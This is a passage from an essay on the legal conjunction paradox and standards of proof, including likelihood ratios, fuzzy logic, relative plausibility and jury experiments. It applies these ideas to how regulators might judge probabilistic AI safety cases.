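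Schwartz and Sober's count depends on reading "each" and "every" to mean each element separately, and "all" to mean the elements together. Alabama's civil instructions, as quoted in their online *Appendix* (2017), direct a verdict for a plaintiff who has proved "all the above", and Schwartz and Sober count them as free of the paradox. They also count Montana's and the Sixth Circuit's criminal instructions as free of it, although both direct a conviction if the prosecution has proved "all" the elements. Moving the Montana and Sixth Circuit sets and the nine in the table's fourth row into the problem group would raise its total from 26 of 92 to 37, still a minority.

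### Verdicts by questionnaire

In some civil trials the judge asks for a special verdict, in which the jury answers a series of questions instead of naming the winner. On California's model form for negligence, the jury decides whether the defendant was negligent, whether the negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm, and what the damages are, in that order. If the jury answers no to either of the first two questions, the defendant wins. If it answers yes to both, it cannot record a doubt that both are true together, except by awarding no money.

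Such a form looks very much like an element-wise standard, as Schwartz and Sober acknowledge. The order of the questions may make the problem worse. A jury considers harm only after it has found negligence, so it may well treat negligence as settled. If it is 60% sure of each answer, the 60% for harm is then conditional on negligence, and the probability of both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whether or not the elements are independent. The argument from dependence, which narrows the gap elsewhere, does not help in this case.

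Jurors may not work through the form that way. Research on jury decisions suggests that they piece the evidence together into a single story, and they could choose a verdict first and then fill in the answers to match. Scholars also disagree about which side the forms favour in practice, since a long list of questions can confuse a jury and make it less willing to find for the plaintiff. Judges almost never use special verdicts in criminal trials, and nobody has established how common they are in civil ones.

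Federal courts can also use a form that asks the jury for an overall verdict as well as answers to specific questions. Schwartz and Sober point out that a judge could word this form so that the plaintiff must get both a yes on every element and a favourable verdict on the whole claim to win.

### Do the instructions say that each element is enough?

Allen and Lively had earlier concluded that there was "no ambiguity about the law". They were answering Nance, who thought that "every" could mean all of them together in a federal model instruction requiring the plaintiff to prove "every essential element" of the claim. Allen and Lively pointed to the instruction's next sentence, which directs a verdict for the defendant if the proof fails on "any" element. They argued that a jury has to consider each element separately to apply that sentence.

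As Nance and later Schwartz and Sober replied, the sentence means that a plaintiff who fails to prove any one element loses, but it leaves open whether proving each element separately is enough to win. The same reply applies to much of the case law that Allen and Lively collected. Florida's courts, for example, have repeatedly said that a plaintiff must establish each element of the claim, but they may not have considered whether the elements must also be proved together. Allen and Lively found no Florida case on that question.

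Other instructions give Allen and Lively much better support. The federal fraud instruction ends by directing jurors to find for a plaintiff who has established "each of these elements". Illinois has similar wording for negligence, and Schwartz and Sober themselves count it among the instructions that reproduce the paradox. The two sides therefore agree that some judges tell juries that proving each element is enough. They disagree about how many judges do so and how to interpret instructions that don't specify this.

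Those instructions require proof of each element and mention no further requirement. Allen and Lively fairly point out, against Nance, that such a rule is consistent with any number of further requirements, and that this does not show the law has adopted one. But the omission does not show that the law has rejected one either. Schwartz and Sober fill this gap by assuming that jurors will judge the whole story unless someone tells them not to. The text of the instructions cannot settle whether jurors actually think this way.

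American courts routinely refer to elements, but most have not clearly adopted the rule that proving each one is enough, so a regulator cannot cite them as a precedent for approving a safety case claim by claim. A regulator that borrowed the courts' usual wording and required a developer to "prove every claim" would also leave open whether proving each claim is enough.

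## Can probability theory or another logic remove the paradox?

Schwartz and Sober avoid the paradox by denying that proof of each element is enough. Other scholars have looked for other ways to measure or combine proof. Some of their measures would let a claimant who proves each element win without contradiction. If one of these measures worked for safety cases, a regulator could approve a case claim by claim without accepting the extra doubt.

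### Measuring support instead of probability

In 1987 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging evidence by its likelihood ratio. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) defines this as the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a model that lacks a dangerous ability always scores low on a test, while a model that has the ability scores low one time in four because the testers fail to draw it out. A low score then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.25, or 4, in favour of the claim that the model lacks the ability.

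Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, says what to do with the ratio:

- odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Someone who thought the ability was equally likely to be absent or present starts at odds of 1 to 1. After the low score, the odds that it is absent are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8.

Suppose two independent claims each start at a probability of 0.5, and each has its own item of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each claim rises to 0.8. The probability that both are true rises from 0.25 to 0.64, so the odds rise from 1 to 3 up to 16 to 9. That is a factor of about 5.3, compared with 4 for either claim alone. On this measure, combining the claims made the case stronger. Dawid wrote that the support for a conjunction, suitably measured, "exceeds that supplied by any of its constituents".

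The ratio for a pair of claims can be lower than the ratio for one of them. If the two claims have ratios of 4 and 1.1, the ratio for the pair is only about 2.2. *Legal Probabilism* reports that the philosopher Rafal Urbaniak raised this kind of objection in 2019. But as long as each item of evidence bears only on its own claim, the ratio for the pair cannot fall below the lower of the two, so if both claims reach a required ratio, the pair does too.

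But a high ratio can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose the five claims in the cyberattack example are independent, each starts at 0.5, and each has evidence with a ratio of 19. Each claim ends at 0.95. The ratio for all five together is about 106, yet the probability that all five are true is only 0.774. The ratio is so large because that probability started at only 1 in 32. Adding a sixth claim of the same kind would raise the ratio and lower the probability.

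How much a ratio of 106 proves depends on the starting probability. It would raise a probability of 50% to 99%, and one of 1% to about 52%. Lawyers have never settled which starting probability to use. *Legal Probabilism* notes that the presumption of innocence seems to require a very low starting probability of guilt, but that it is unclear whether 0.001 is low enough or whether it should be 0.000001. A regulator that presumes a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise has the same difficulty.

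Likelihood ratios would still be a good way to report a single test, because a developer and a regulator may disagree about how likely a new model is to be dangerous and yet agree on how often a dangerous model would pass the test. But the decision to allow a release depends on how probable the harm is, which a likelihood ratio alone does not give.

### Comparing the claim with each alternative

Edward Cheng, an evidence scholar, proposes that courts compare the plaintiff's story with the defendant's instead of holding the plaintiff's story to a fixed probability threshold. *Varieties of Legal Probabilism* (Stefaniak and Urbaniak, 2018) explains the reasoning. If wrongly finding for the plaintiff and wrongly finding for the defendant are equally bad, a court minimizes the expected harm from error by choosing whichever story is more probable on the evidence, even if neither reaches 50%.

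In their example, the plaintiff says that the defendant was speeding and that the crash injured her neck. Suppose that these elements are independent and that each has a probability of 0.6. There are four possible stories:

| Was the defendant speeding? | Did the crash cause the injury? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.36 |
| Yes | No | 0.24 |
| No | Yes | 0.24 |
| No | No | 0.16 |

The plaintiff's story is more probable than each of the other three, so she wins whichever one the defendant adopts. The same is true for any number of independent elements, as long as each is more likely true than false. Nesson had made the same comparison in 1985 when he defended verdicts reached element by element.

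The probabilities of the other three stories add up to 0.64, so it is 64% likely that something in the winning story is false. Urbaniak objects that Cheng splits the denial of the plaintiff's claim into three pieces and never compares the claim with the denial as a whole. Stefaniak and Urbaniak add that speeding and neck injury may well not be independent, and if they aren't, Cheng cannot get his figures by multiplying.

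The winner can also depend on how someone divides the alternatives. Clermont (2013), in *Death of Paradox*, quotes an example from his colleague George Hay in which someone dies after taking a drug that came from one of two manufacturers. It is 60% likely that the first manufacturer made the drug, and 60% likely that the drug caused the death. The probability that the first manufacturer's drug caused the death is 0.36, the probability that the second's did is 0.24, and the probability that the drug did not cause the death is 0.40. The case against the first manufacturer loses because 0.36 is less than 0.40. But if the court divides the 0.40 by who made the drug, into 0.24 and 0.16, the case against the first manufacturer becomes the most probable alternative, even though the evidence has not changed.

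Cheng's rule makes more sense where the parties narrow the dispute. Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Probability in Juridical Proof*, considers a plaintiff's story with a probability of 40% and a defendant's with 20%. A 50% threshold favours the defendant, although the plaintiff's story is twice as likely. If neither side argues for anything else, a court has some reason to ignore the remaining 40%, because the court has to find for one of them and neither can fairly complain about a possibility it chose not to raise.

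A developer and a regulator cannot narrow a safety case in this way. If they agree to ignore some route by which the model might help an attacker, the route still exists, and the people the attack would hurt did not agree to ignore it. The alternatives also multiply as a safety case gets longer. With 100 independent claims at 0.95, the story on which all of them are true has a probability of about 0.6%, but it is still 19 times as probable as any story on which one particular claim is false and the rest are true. Under Cheng's rule the developer would win every comparison even though the case was 99.4% likely to contain a false claim. A regulator has to add together the probabilities of all the ways a release could do harm, however improbable each one is.

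### Applying the threshold to the whole claim

Stefaniak and Urbaniak concluded that none of the probabilistic proposals they surveyed fully succeeded. In 2019 Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan defended a simpler one. *Legal Probabilism* describes it as a holistic approach in which the court assesses the probability of the whole claim given all the evidence.

In Di Bello's calculation, the court weighs each item of evidence against the whole claim rather than one element of it. Suppose a regulator starts at even odds on the top claim of the cyberattack case. The model gets a low test score, which is 4 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. In a trial, beginners fail to mount an attack with the model's help, which is 5 times as probable if the claim is true. If the two results are independent given whether the claim is true, the odds become 20 to 1, or about 95%. But if one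 team set up both the test and the trial and could have spoiled both, the beginners' failure may be only 1.5 times as probable if the claim is true, once the regulator knows the test score. The odds are then 6 to 1, or about 86%.

The regulator never multiplies the probabilities of the supporting claims, although the product rule still holds. The rule that proof of each element is enough no longer holds, so Hedden and Colyvan end up close to Schwartz and Sober. Di Bello argues that the calculation succeeds if Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo's solution to the paradox does, and he does not offer it as an independent solution. Allen and Pardo's solution is to compare the two sides' explanations as wholes.

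Allen responded to Hedden and Colyvan in 2020, and Allen and Pardo wrote in *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility* (2023) that explanationism was replacing probability theory as the best account of legal proof. Di Bello reports two of their complaints about probabilistic standards: that probability theory does not specify which numbers a juror should start from, and that working out the probability of a claim means considering every other way the world might have been. Di Bello answers the second complaint by calculating the probability only over the possibilities that the parties leave open. That is reasonable for a trial, but in a safety case the possibilities that everyone left out are a likely source of accidents.

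Such calculations are usually done with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each claim or item of evidence to those that depend on it. Each claim or item has a table of conditional probabilities, and software uses these tables to work out the probability of any claim given everything else. Littlewood and Wright used a Bayesian network for their two arguments about safety software.

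A small network can show how claims depend on each other, which a list of thresholds leaves out. Suppose the testing team in the cyberattack example is 90% likely to be careful. If it is careful, claims 1 and 2 (that the tests cover the right kinds of help, and that they drew out the model's full ability) are each 99% likely to be true, independently of each other. If it is careless, each is only 60% likely. Each claim then has an overall probability of 95.1%, and the probability that both are true is 91.8%. Now suppose a reviewer discovers that claim 2 is false. The probability that the team is careless rises from 10% to 82%, and the probability of claim 1 falls to 67%, which a regulator would miss if it had already accepted claim 1 at 95% and did not revisit it.

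Larger networks need many probabilities. A claim that depends on five others, each true or false, needs a table with 32 entries, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. In *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, Meester comments on two attempts at a Bayesian analysis of a criminal case known as Simonshaven. He argues that analysing a full case in this way is not feasible, and that assigning actual numbers to the probabilities raises serious problems. He does not oppose the method itself, since he co-wrote one of the papers that *Legal Probabilism* cites for the use of networks on whole cases. The dispute has since widened into one about complexity. In *Legal Systems and Complexity*, Tuzet (2025) examines Allen's views on the subject and asks how a legal system that is itself complex can tame the complexity of the world. A network reduces that complexity by leaving things out, and someone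 has to defend each omission.

Judges also disagree about such reasoning. England's Court of Appeal criticized it in *Re A (Children)* in 2018, and Hunt and Mostyn (2019) replied that the criticism was unjustified and that the probability statements in question were valid and useful.

Even an accurate probability may not amount to proof. In *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, Ross discusses a well-known puzzle in which a bus injures a pedestrian and nobody knows whose bus it was. The Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses on that route. Its liability is therefore more likely than not, but many people feel that a court should not hold it liable on that ground alone. Ross asks whether this reaction is justified or merely a prejudice against statistics. One of several justifications philosophers have offered is that the statistic would be the same whichever company's bus had hit the pedestrian.

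The parallel in a safety case would be a developer that did not test its model but pointed out that 97 of the last 100 comparable models had proved harmless. A regulator should count that figure as evidence, but it would be the same even if this model were dangerous. A regulator that applies its threshold to the whole case therefore has reason to demand evidence about the particular model as well.

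### Treating an argument as a chain

Clermont would change the logic instead. He takes his rule from fuzzy logic, a system in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. A man might belong to the set of tall men to degree 0.3 and to the set of smart men to degree 0.4. Multiplying would make him a member of the set of tall, smart men only to degree 0.12, which seems wrong, since being not very smart does not make him any shorter. Fuzzy logic gives 0.3, the lower of the two figures:

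- truth(*A* and *B*) = the smaller of truth(*A*) and truth(*B*)

Clermont's *Common Sense on Standards of Proof* (2018) applies this to verdicts. If a plaintiff proves one element to 0.70 and another to 0.60, the whole claim is proved to 0.60, because it is only as strong as its weakest element. A claim whose elements all meet the standard of proof then meets it as a whole, and the paradox disappears.

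Clermont accepts that 0.70 × 0.60 is 0.42 but argues that this is the wrong measure for a trial. It is the probability that both elements would turn out true if someone could reveal the facts, and in a trial nobody ever will. He treats a juror's 0.70 as a degree of belief, which measures how fully the evidence has proved the element. Much of the remaining 0.30 may be uncommitted because the evidence is thin, rather than belief that the element is false. He also cites historians, who accept stories made up of ten or more facts, each believed to degree 0.90, although multiplying would put the probability of the whole story at 35% or less.

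The weakest-link rule gives the wrong answer when failures can be counted. Imagine 1,000 sites, each protected by 100 safety devices. Each device works 99% of the time and fails independently of the others. At each site, the developer claims that all 100 devices will work when needed. The rule gives that claim a strength of 0.99, so one would expect it to be true at about 990 sites. But multiplying the 100 probabilities gives 0.366, and an inspector who tested every device would find all 100 working at about 366 sites.

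Another of Clermont's colleagues raised a similar objection with him. Suppose the Black Death killed 500 of a town's 1,000 people, and a historian knows nothing more about any of them. Each person has a 50% chance of having died of it. By the weakest-link rule, the chance that the plague killed all 1,000 is also 50%, although the historian knows it killed only half.

Clermont accepts that multiplying is right for statistics of this kind and for predictions, such as a judge's estimate of several future events when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction. But a safety case is largely a prediction. The top claim of the cyberattack case concerns what will happen after the release, and claim 5 is explicitly a forecast. So by Clermont's own reasoning, a regulator should multiply, at least for those parts. Courts seldom learn whether a verdict was correct, but a regulator may well learn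 whether its decision was, because attackers will try the model.

Calling a reviewer's 99% a judgement rather than a statistic does not remove the paradox either. Over many safety cases, an auditor could count how many of the claims she rated at 99% proved false, just as the inspector counts failed devices. If her 99% is unrelated to how often she is wrong, the regulator cannot tell how much risk it accepts by relying on her.

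Clermont's idea of uncommitted belief is more useful to a regulator than his weakest-link rule for combining beliefs. In one of his examples, a juror believes a fact to degree 0.40, disbelieves it to degree 0.20 and leaves 0.40 uncommitted. Clermont would let the plaintiff win a civil case with those numbers. For criminal trials, he suggests that belief in guilt should outweigh disbelief and uncommitted belief together, so the same numbers would lead to an acquittal. A safety regulator could treat the developer like the prosecutor, so that anything untested counts against approval. It could do this without the weakest-link rule, which Clermont takes from fuzzy logic. Uncommitted belief comes from the theory of belief functions. In that theory, if independent bodies of evidence support one claim to 0.70 and another to 0.60, they support the two together to only 0.42, whereas the weakest-link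 rule gives 0.60.

### The preface paradox

A puzzle about books shows why good reasons for believing each claim may not be good reasons for believing them all. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson imagined an author who believes every statement in his book but writes in the preface that some are probably wrong. He has checked each statement, but he knows that equally careful authors still make mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable, yet his beliefs cannot all be true.

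Makinson resolved the paradox by giving up the principle that someone who believes *A* and believes *B* should also believe *A* and *B* together. In *Beliefs and Probabilities*, Clermont (2023) tries to keep that principle. He argues that the statements in the book express beliefs, which the author may combine, while the preface expresses a probability. For ten independent statements that are each 90% likely to be true, the probability of at least one error is 65%. He advises using beliefs when deciding whether to publish and probabilities when placing a bet.

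He also concedes that a book of a thousand propositions would contain an error, and that the number of propositions is itself evidence of a mistake. He allows that, given this evidence, disbelief in the whole set may outweigh belief in it. A reviewer of a long safety case is in the same position as Makinson's author. She can examine 100 claims, have good reason to accept each one, and still expect that one is false. If the argument needs all 100, she should not accept its conclusion just because she has accepted every claim. Approving a release is also much more like placing a bet than publishing a book, since an author can correct a mistake in the next edition.

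Clermont fears that people who gave up the principle could hardly reason at all, because almost every inference joins several beliefs together. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz describes a milder version, in which people believe the conjunction unless its probability falls below the threshold for belief. That allows nearly all everyday reasoning, because a few steps add little doubt. In a safety case with 100 claims, a regulator following this version would have to check the probability of the whole.

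## Does comparing explanations avoid the problem?

In Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo's theory of legal proof, relative plausibility, jurors judge the case as a whole by comparing the two sides' explanations of the evidence, without working out how probable the case is. Allen and Pardo say that avoiding the conjunction paradox is one of the main reasons to prefer their theory to a probabilistic one. Whether the theory avoids the paradox depends on what they mean by "plausible", which has proved hard to determine.

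### From two explanations to a verdict

Take again the plaintiff who says that the defendant was speeding and that the crash injured her neck. Suppose the defendant answers that he was within the limit and that her neck has hurt since a fall years ago. The jury has seen photographs of long skid marks, and a scan from a month before the crash that showed a healthy neck. On Allen and Pardo's account, the jurors reach a verdict roughly like this:

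1. Each side offers an explanation of what happened. Jurors may construct one of their own, but they don't have to.
2. The jurors compare the explanations. They consider whether each is consistent with the evidence, how much of the evidence it covers, whether its parts fit together, and whether it agrees with what they know about the world. The defendant does badly here, because the scan conflicts with an old injury and he has no account of the skid marks.
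3. The jurors check that the explanation they prefer contains every element of the legal claim. If the plaintiff's own account had the defendant driving carefully, she would lose even if the jurors believed all of it.

The standard of proof determines how good the winning explanation has to be. In the current version of this view, from *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof* (Pardo 2026), a plaintiff under the preponderance standard needs a better explanation than the alternatives. The prosecution in a criminal trial needs more than that, because a plausible innocent explanation can raise a reasonable doubt even if it is weaker than the prosecution's. The clear and convincing evidence standard falls somewhere in between.

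The philosopher Larry Laudan thought that criminal trials ruled out any theory based on comparing explanations, because guilt may be the best explanation of the evidence even when the prosecution has not proved it beyond a reasonable doubt. Pardo replies that the law can still use the comparison but set its own threshold above "best". This answers Laudan, but *Relative plausibility and a prescriptive theory of evidence assessment* (2019) objects that it makes it less clear what jurors are comparing. If any plausible innocent explanation is enough for an acquittal, jurors could test the defence's explanation against a minimum without comparing it with the prosecution's. They would also need to know how plausible an explanation must be to meet that minimum, which is as hard to specify as the probability that amounts to proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

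Judges as well as juries assess evidence in this way, according to Pardo. An American judge can end a case before, during or after the trial if no reasonable jury could find for the party with the burden of proof. In deciding this, courts refer to five things:

- whether the evidence is consistent with a party's explanation;
- whether evidence is missing for an important part of it;
- what the evidence would have looked like if events had gone differently;
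- how well the explanation fits background knowledge;
- whether there is any plausible alternative.

A safety reviewer could use the same list almost unchanged. But it sets a low standard, because the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury *could* find for that party. When a case properly goes to a jury, two juries may therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence without either making a mistake. A developer might reasonably object if two teams at the same regulator reached opposite conclusions about its safety case.

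Pardo also doubts that any standard of proof can be tuned, as Laudan hoped, to produce a chosen ratio of errors. A precise threshold would produce a precise ratio only if a judge could measure the strength of the evidence that precisely, and then the jury would have nothing left to do. A regulator that compared explanations would face the same difficulty. It could say which explanation it found better and why, but not how often its approvals would turn out to be wrong.

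### Three versions of the theory

In a 2019 special issue of *The International Journal of Evidence & Proof* on relative plausibility, Schwartz and Sober's *What is Relative Plausibility?* objected that Allen and Pardo's account could be read as at least three different theories. Each theory answers the paradox differently.

The mildest version, which Schwartz and Sober call "anti-halfism", still uses probability and drops only the 50% threshold. As under Cheng's rule, the more probable explanation wins even if its probability is below 50%. In the speeding case, the plaintiff's explanation has a probability of 0.36, while that of a defendant who denies both elements has a probability of 0.16. The plaintiff therefore wins, and since she has also proved each element, there is no conflict.

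But the defendant can do better by explaining less. If he leaves out the old fall and says only that he was not speeding, his position has a probability of 0.40, and he wins. He would do even better by saying only that some part of her claim is false, which was Urbaniak's objection to Cheng. Allen and Pardo allow a party's explanation to consist of several possibilities joined by "or", so they cannot simply exclude such answers. They could reply that a bare denial is a poor explanation because it explains nothing. That reply is sensible, but it means that the better explanation is not always the more probable one, whereas this version of the theory treats plausibility as probability.

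Schwartz and Sober also point out that defendants often need no alternative explanation. A company blamed for a plaintiff's illness may argue that she hasn't shown its chemical was the cause, without naming another cause. The two positions then cover every possibility and their probabilities add up to 1, so the more probable one is always above one half. The comparative standard becomes the same as the ordinary one, and the paradox returns. Anti-halfism makes a difference only when jurors recognize a substantial probability that neither side's explanation is true and choose between them anyway. Schwartz and Sober say that nobody has shown that jurors do this. A jury might instead ignore the possibilities that neither side raised, or guess at what they are.

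In another version, which Schwartz and Sober call "probabilistic holism", jurors judge how probable the whole claim is without putting figures on its elements. They need only make sure that each element is at least as probable as the whole. This avoids the paradox because the jury applies the standard to the whole claim and uses the elements as a check, which is Schwartz and Sober's own solution. Comparing explanations plays no part in it. They see no sense in a stricter form in which wholes have probabilities and elements have none. An element such as carelessness is itself made up of smaller facts, like how fast the defendant drove and how well he could see, so it is as much a whole as the claim is.

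The most radical version rejects probability altogether. If plausibility is not a probability, the product rule does not apply to it, so nobody can derive the paradox. Schwartz and Sober ask what rules plausibility follows instead, and in particular whether "X and Y" can be more plausible than X alone.

If the answer is no, an explanation may lose plausibility with each added part, and Allen and Pardo need a rule for how much it loses. Multiplying is one such rule, and Clermont's weakest-link rule is another. If the answer is yes, a more plausible explanation can be less likely to be true. Irvine (2024), in *Paradoxes and Probabilities*, recalls a famous experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people thought that a fictional woman called Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The longer description makes a better story, but it can't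 be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

### Does comparing explanations lead back to probability?

Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, gives a reason to think that the radical version cannot be made consistent. The argument uses a result that Richard Cox published in 1946. Suppose that jurors' judgements of plausibility can be written as numbers, and that they meet a few modest conditions. Jurors reach the same conclusion whichever order they take the evidence in. They don't count anything twice, they ignore what is irrelevant, and they treat equivalent states of knowledge alike. Cox showed that the numbers can then be rescaled so that they obey the rules of probability. For Lazic, comparing two explanations therefore amounts to working out the odds between them:

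- relative plausibility = P(*H*₁ | *E*) / P(*H*₂ | *E*)

Here *H*₁ is the plaintiff's or prosecution's explanation, *H*₂ is the particular explanation the defence puts forward, and *E* is the evidence.

Lazic concludes that relative plausibility and probability theory are not rivals. Allen and Pardo describe the jury's task, which is to compare explanations, and probability theory supplies a way to carry it out. Similarly, a computer that turns the numbers 5, 6, 1, 8, 3 into 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 is sorting them, and it could use any of several procedures. Finding fault with one procedure doesn't show whether the computer is sorting. It doesn't matter that jurors never do the calculation, because Lazic offers the odds as a benchmark for good reasoning, not as a description of how jurors reason.

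An explanationist can reject the argument's first step by denying that comparing explanations requires numbers. A juror may be sure that one explanation is better than another without assigning a number to either, just as someone may prefer one novel to another. Cox's result does not apply to judgements of that kind. But a regulator would find it hard to rely only on them. It has to combine dozens of pieces of evidence, decide whether the safe explanation is better by a wide enough margin, and treat developers consistently. Each of these tasks requires judging how much better one explanation is than another, and Cox's conditions are reasonable demands on such judgements.

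If Lazic is right, the product rule still applies to each explanation, whatever jurors compare it with. Wittlin (2019) had reached a similar view in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, part of the special issue. Wittlin argued that relative plausibility can be understood as probability theory under the constraints of a typical trial, and that it has the conjunction problem too. It also lacks any objective way to measure the strength of evidence, which Allen and Pardo had presented as a fault of probability theory. Wittlin did not think either problem seriously threatened the accuracy of verdicts.

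### Poor explanations and long ones

Odds of 2 to 1 between two explanations are consistent with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, but also with 0.04 and 0.02. In the second case, the more probable explanation is still almost certainly false. Philosophers of science have long raised this objection to inferring that the best explanation of the evidence is true, because the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot.

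Allen and Pardo have answers to this problem for trials. The two sides know the facts and have strong reasons to find good explanations, and if both fail, jurors may construct their own. A judge can also throw out a claim when there is no evidence for an important part of it, even if the other side's explanation is worse. In criminal cases, having the better explanation is not enough to convict. These answers work well when someone has the motive and the means to find the true explanation, but less well in a new field, where neither side may have imagined it. The judge's review doesn't help much there either, since it removes only explanations that no reasonable jury could accept.

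A second objection is that details often make an explanation better without making it more probable. Suppose the plaintiff adds that the defendant was speeding because he was late for work, and a text message to his boss supports this. Her explanation now covers the message and supplies a motive. The message may well make it more probable that he was speeding. But on the same evidence, "he was speeding because he was late for work" cannot be more probable than "he was speeding", since he may have been speeding for some other reason.

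Lazic allows for this by penalising complicated explanations. Suppose the prosecution argues that the accused committed a murder alone, the defence argues that six people with no connection to one another committed it together, and the evidence fits both explanations equally well. The defence's explanation needs far more unlikely assumptions, so a juror should divide its weight by some factor. Lazic leaves the size of that factor to judgement, as with the strength of a motive or the credibility of a witness.

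*Relative plausibility and a prescriptive theory of evidence assessment* proposes a remedy: anyone who advises fact-finders to look for simplicity, coherence or coverage should first find out whether explanations with these qualities are more often true, and recommend only the qualities for which this holds. Allen and Pardo have less need to do this because they set out to describe how trials work, not to advise anyone. A regulator choosing a standard does need to, because it wants its approvals to be correct.

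Allen and Pardo reply that jurors choose an explanation as a whole and then see whether it "includes" each element of a claim. Choosing a single explanation first prevents jurors from accepting one element on one version of events and another element on a version that contradicts the first. It does not make a long explanation any more likely to be true, though, and Schwartz and Sober complain that Allen and Pardo remain vague about how jurors decide that an element is included without treating the claim as a conjunction.

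Length matters less when both explanations are long, because it makes both less probable. This is roughly the situation in many lawsuits. A safety case is more one-sided, because the developer's argument may need all its claims to be true, while a rival explanation may need only one of them to be false.

### How people actually decide

Allen and Pardo present their theory as the best description of how trials work, so it matters whether jurors reason this way. The main evidence comes from Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's research on the story model. In the 1980s they gave mock jurors the evidence from a murder trial and found that people arranged it into a story, with motives and causes, and then looked for the verdict that best fitted the story. People were also more likely to convict when the prosecution's evidence was presented in the order of events and the defence's witness by witness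 than when the formats were swapped. The evidence was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how easily people could build each side's story.

Hastie (2019), in *The case for relative plausibility theory*, broadly supports Allen and Pardo's theory. He calls it a "mostly valid" description of how American jurors reason, but he finds their review of the research incomplete and is less satisfied with the theory as an account of how jurors *should* reason.

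Schwartz and Sober are not persuaded that the story model favours relative plausibility over probability. Jurors who build stories may still require a story to be more than 50% probable. The research also suggests that jurors dislike gaps and fill them with speculation. That counts against anti-halfism, which requires jurors to accept that much of the probability lies outside both stories.

Dan Simon, a legal scholar who studies the psychology of trials, tends to agree with Allen and Pardo's conclusion but not with how they reached it. Simon (2019), in *Thin empirics*, objects that they offer no testable hypotheses and no data, and that the story model is too narrow to support a general theory of how courts find facts. In a part of their rejoinder that Lazic quotes, Allen and Pardo reply that their theory covers much more than jurors' decisions, including how lawyers argue, how judges supervise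 juries, and how the rules of evidence structure a trial. That is a fair reply, and Pardo's material on judges' rulings is evidence about these other parts of a trial. But a theory that covers so much is harder to test, and such evidence cannot show how jurors think.

Irvine's four experiments are the most direct evidence on what people do with several elements. In the first, 766 people recruited online read about a house sale. Steve had described the plumbing as "excellent" although he knew it had needed a repair, and Bill, the buyer, sued him for fraud. Half read a version in which Bill's case was strong, and half read one in which it was weak. Irvine also varied the number of elements Bill had to prove but kept the facts of the dispute the same. Some people saw four elements, which were that the false statement was important, that Steve knew it was false, that Bill reasonably believed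 it, and that relying on it caused Bill's loss. Others saw only two of these.

People gave Bill's case an average probability of 82% when the evidence was strong and 53% when it was weak. The number of elements made no difference. The average was 66% with two elements and 68% with four, and about three-quarters of people in each group found for Bill. A claim with four elements cannot be more probable than a claim with just two of them, and Irvine calculated that people who multiplied the elements' probabilities would have put the four-element case at least 3.8 points lower. The results ruled out a difference that large in that direction.

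An explanationist could welcome this result. The facts were the same whether there were two elements or four, so people who judged Bill's story as a whole would give the same answer in both cases. But they would also be ignoring part of what the law requires of Bill, because under the third step of Allen and Pardo's account they must check every element.

The second experiment tested the wording of the instructions. Some of the 93 participants read that they should find for Bill if he had proved all the elements, and others read an instruction that left open whether that was enough. Bill won 57% of the time with the first wording and 54% with the second. Schwartz and Sober called for this kind of test in their survey of jury instructions, but with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

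In the third experiment, Irvine gave 251 people the probabilities. Each person judged 12 versions of the house dispute with two elements, for example one at 60% and the other at 70%. Irvine explained that the elements were independent and that Bill had to prove his whole case to be more probably true than not. About half of the participants had a short lesson and quiz on probability first, and the others had it at the end. Irvine then worked out which rule came closest to each person's answers:

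| Closest rule | Lesson first (130 people) | Lesson at the end (121 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two probabilities | 71 | 68 |
| Multiply them | 16 | 5 |
| Take the lower | 14 | 6 |
| Take the higher | 5 | 3 |
| Use only one particular element | 7 | 11 |
| No clear rule | 17 | 28 |

More than half of the participants averaged, 8% multiplied, and slightly fewer than that took the lower figure, which is Clermont's weakest-link rule. The lesson helped a little, raising the share who multiplied from 4% to 12%. In four of the 12 versions, both elements were above 50% but their product was below 50%, so the each-element and whole-claim conditions gave opposite verdicts. In those versions, 68% of people found for Bill every time, and 9% found against him every time.

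The last experiment, with 399 people, used words such as "somewhat likely" instead of numbers. Irvine asked 124 of them to turn the words into numbers for each element, and of these, 75 averaged and 6 multiplied.

The participants answered a survey individually and did not discuss the case as a jury would. They also did not have two competing explanations to choose between, so the experiments do not test relative plausibility itself. But the results are strong evidence against the idea that people who judge a whole claim will allow for the number of things that could be wrong with it. Legal training may not solve the problem. In a 1978 study that Irvine describes, Norwegian law students estimated the probability that two facts were both true, such as that a cigarette lighter found in a stolen car belonged to the defendant and that he had left it there. Their estimates were higher than the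 products of the probabilities they gave to the two facts.

### Asking a reviewer for an overall impression

Suppose a regulator adopts a whole-case standard and asks an experienced reviewer how confident she is in the top claim of the cyberattack case. She has given each of the case's five claims a probability of 0.95. If she averages these, as most of Irvine's participants did, she will answer 95%. The regulator will then get the same result as if it had checked the claims one by one, though it will believe it has applied its threshold to the whole argument. If the claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 77.4%.

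Averaging can be even more lenient than an element-wise standard. An element-wise threshold of 0.90 would reject a case with ten necessary claims if nine had a probability of 0.99 and one had a probability of 0.50. The average is 0.94, although the probability that all ten claims are true cannot exceed 0.50. A developer could also raise the average by adding claims that nobody doubts. Irvine suggests testing for this effect in people by adding elements that both sides accept as true and checking whether their overall ratings rise.

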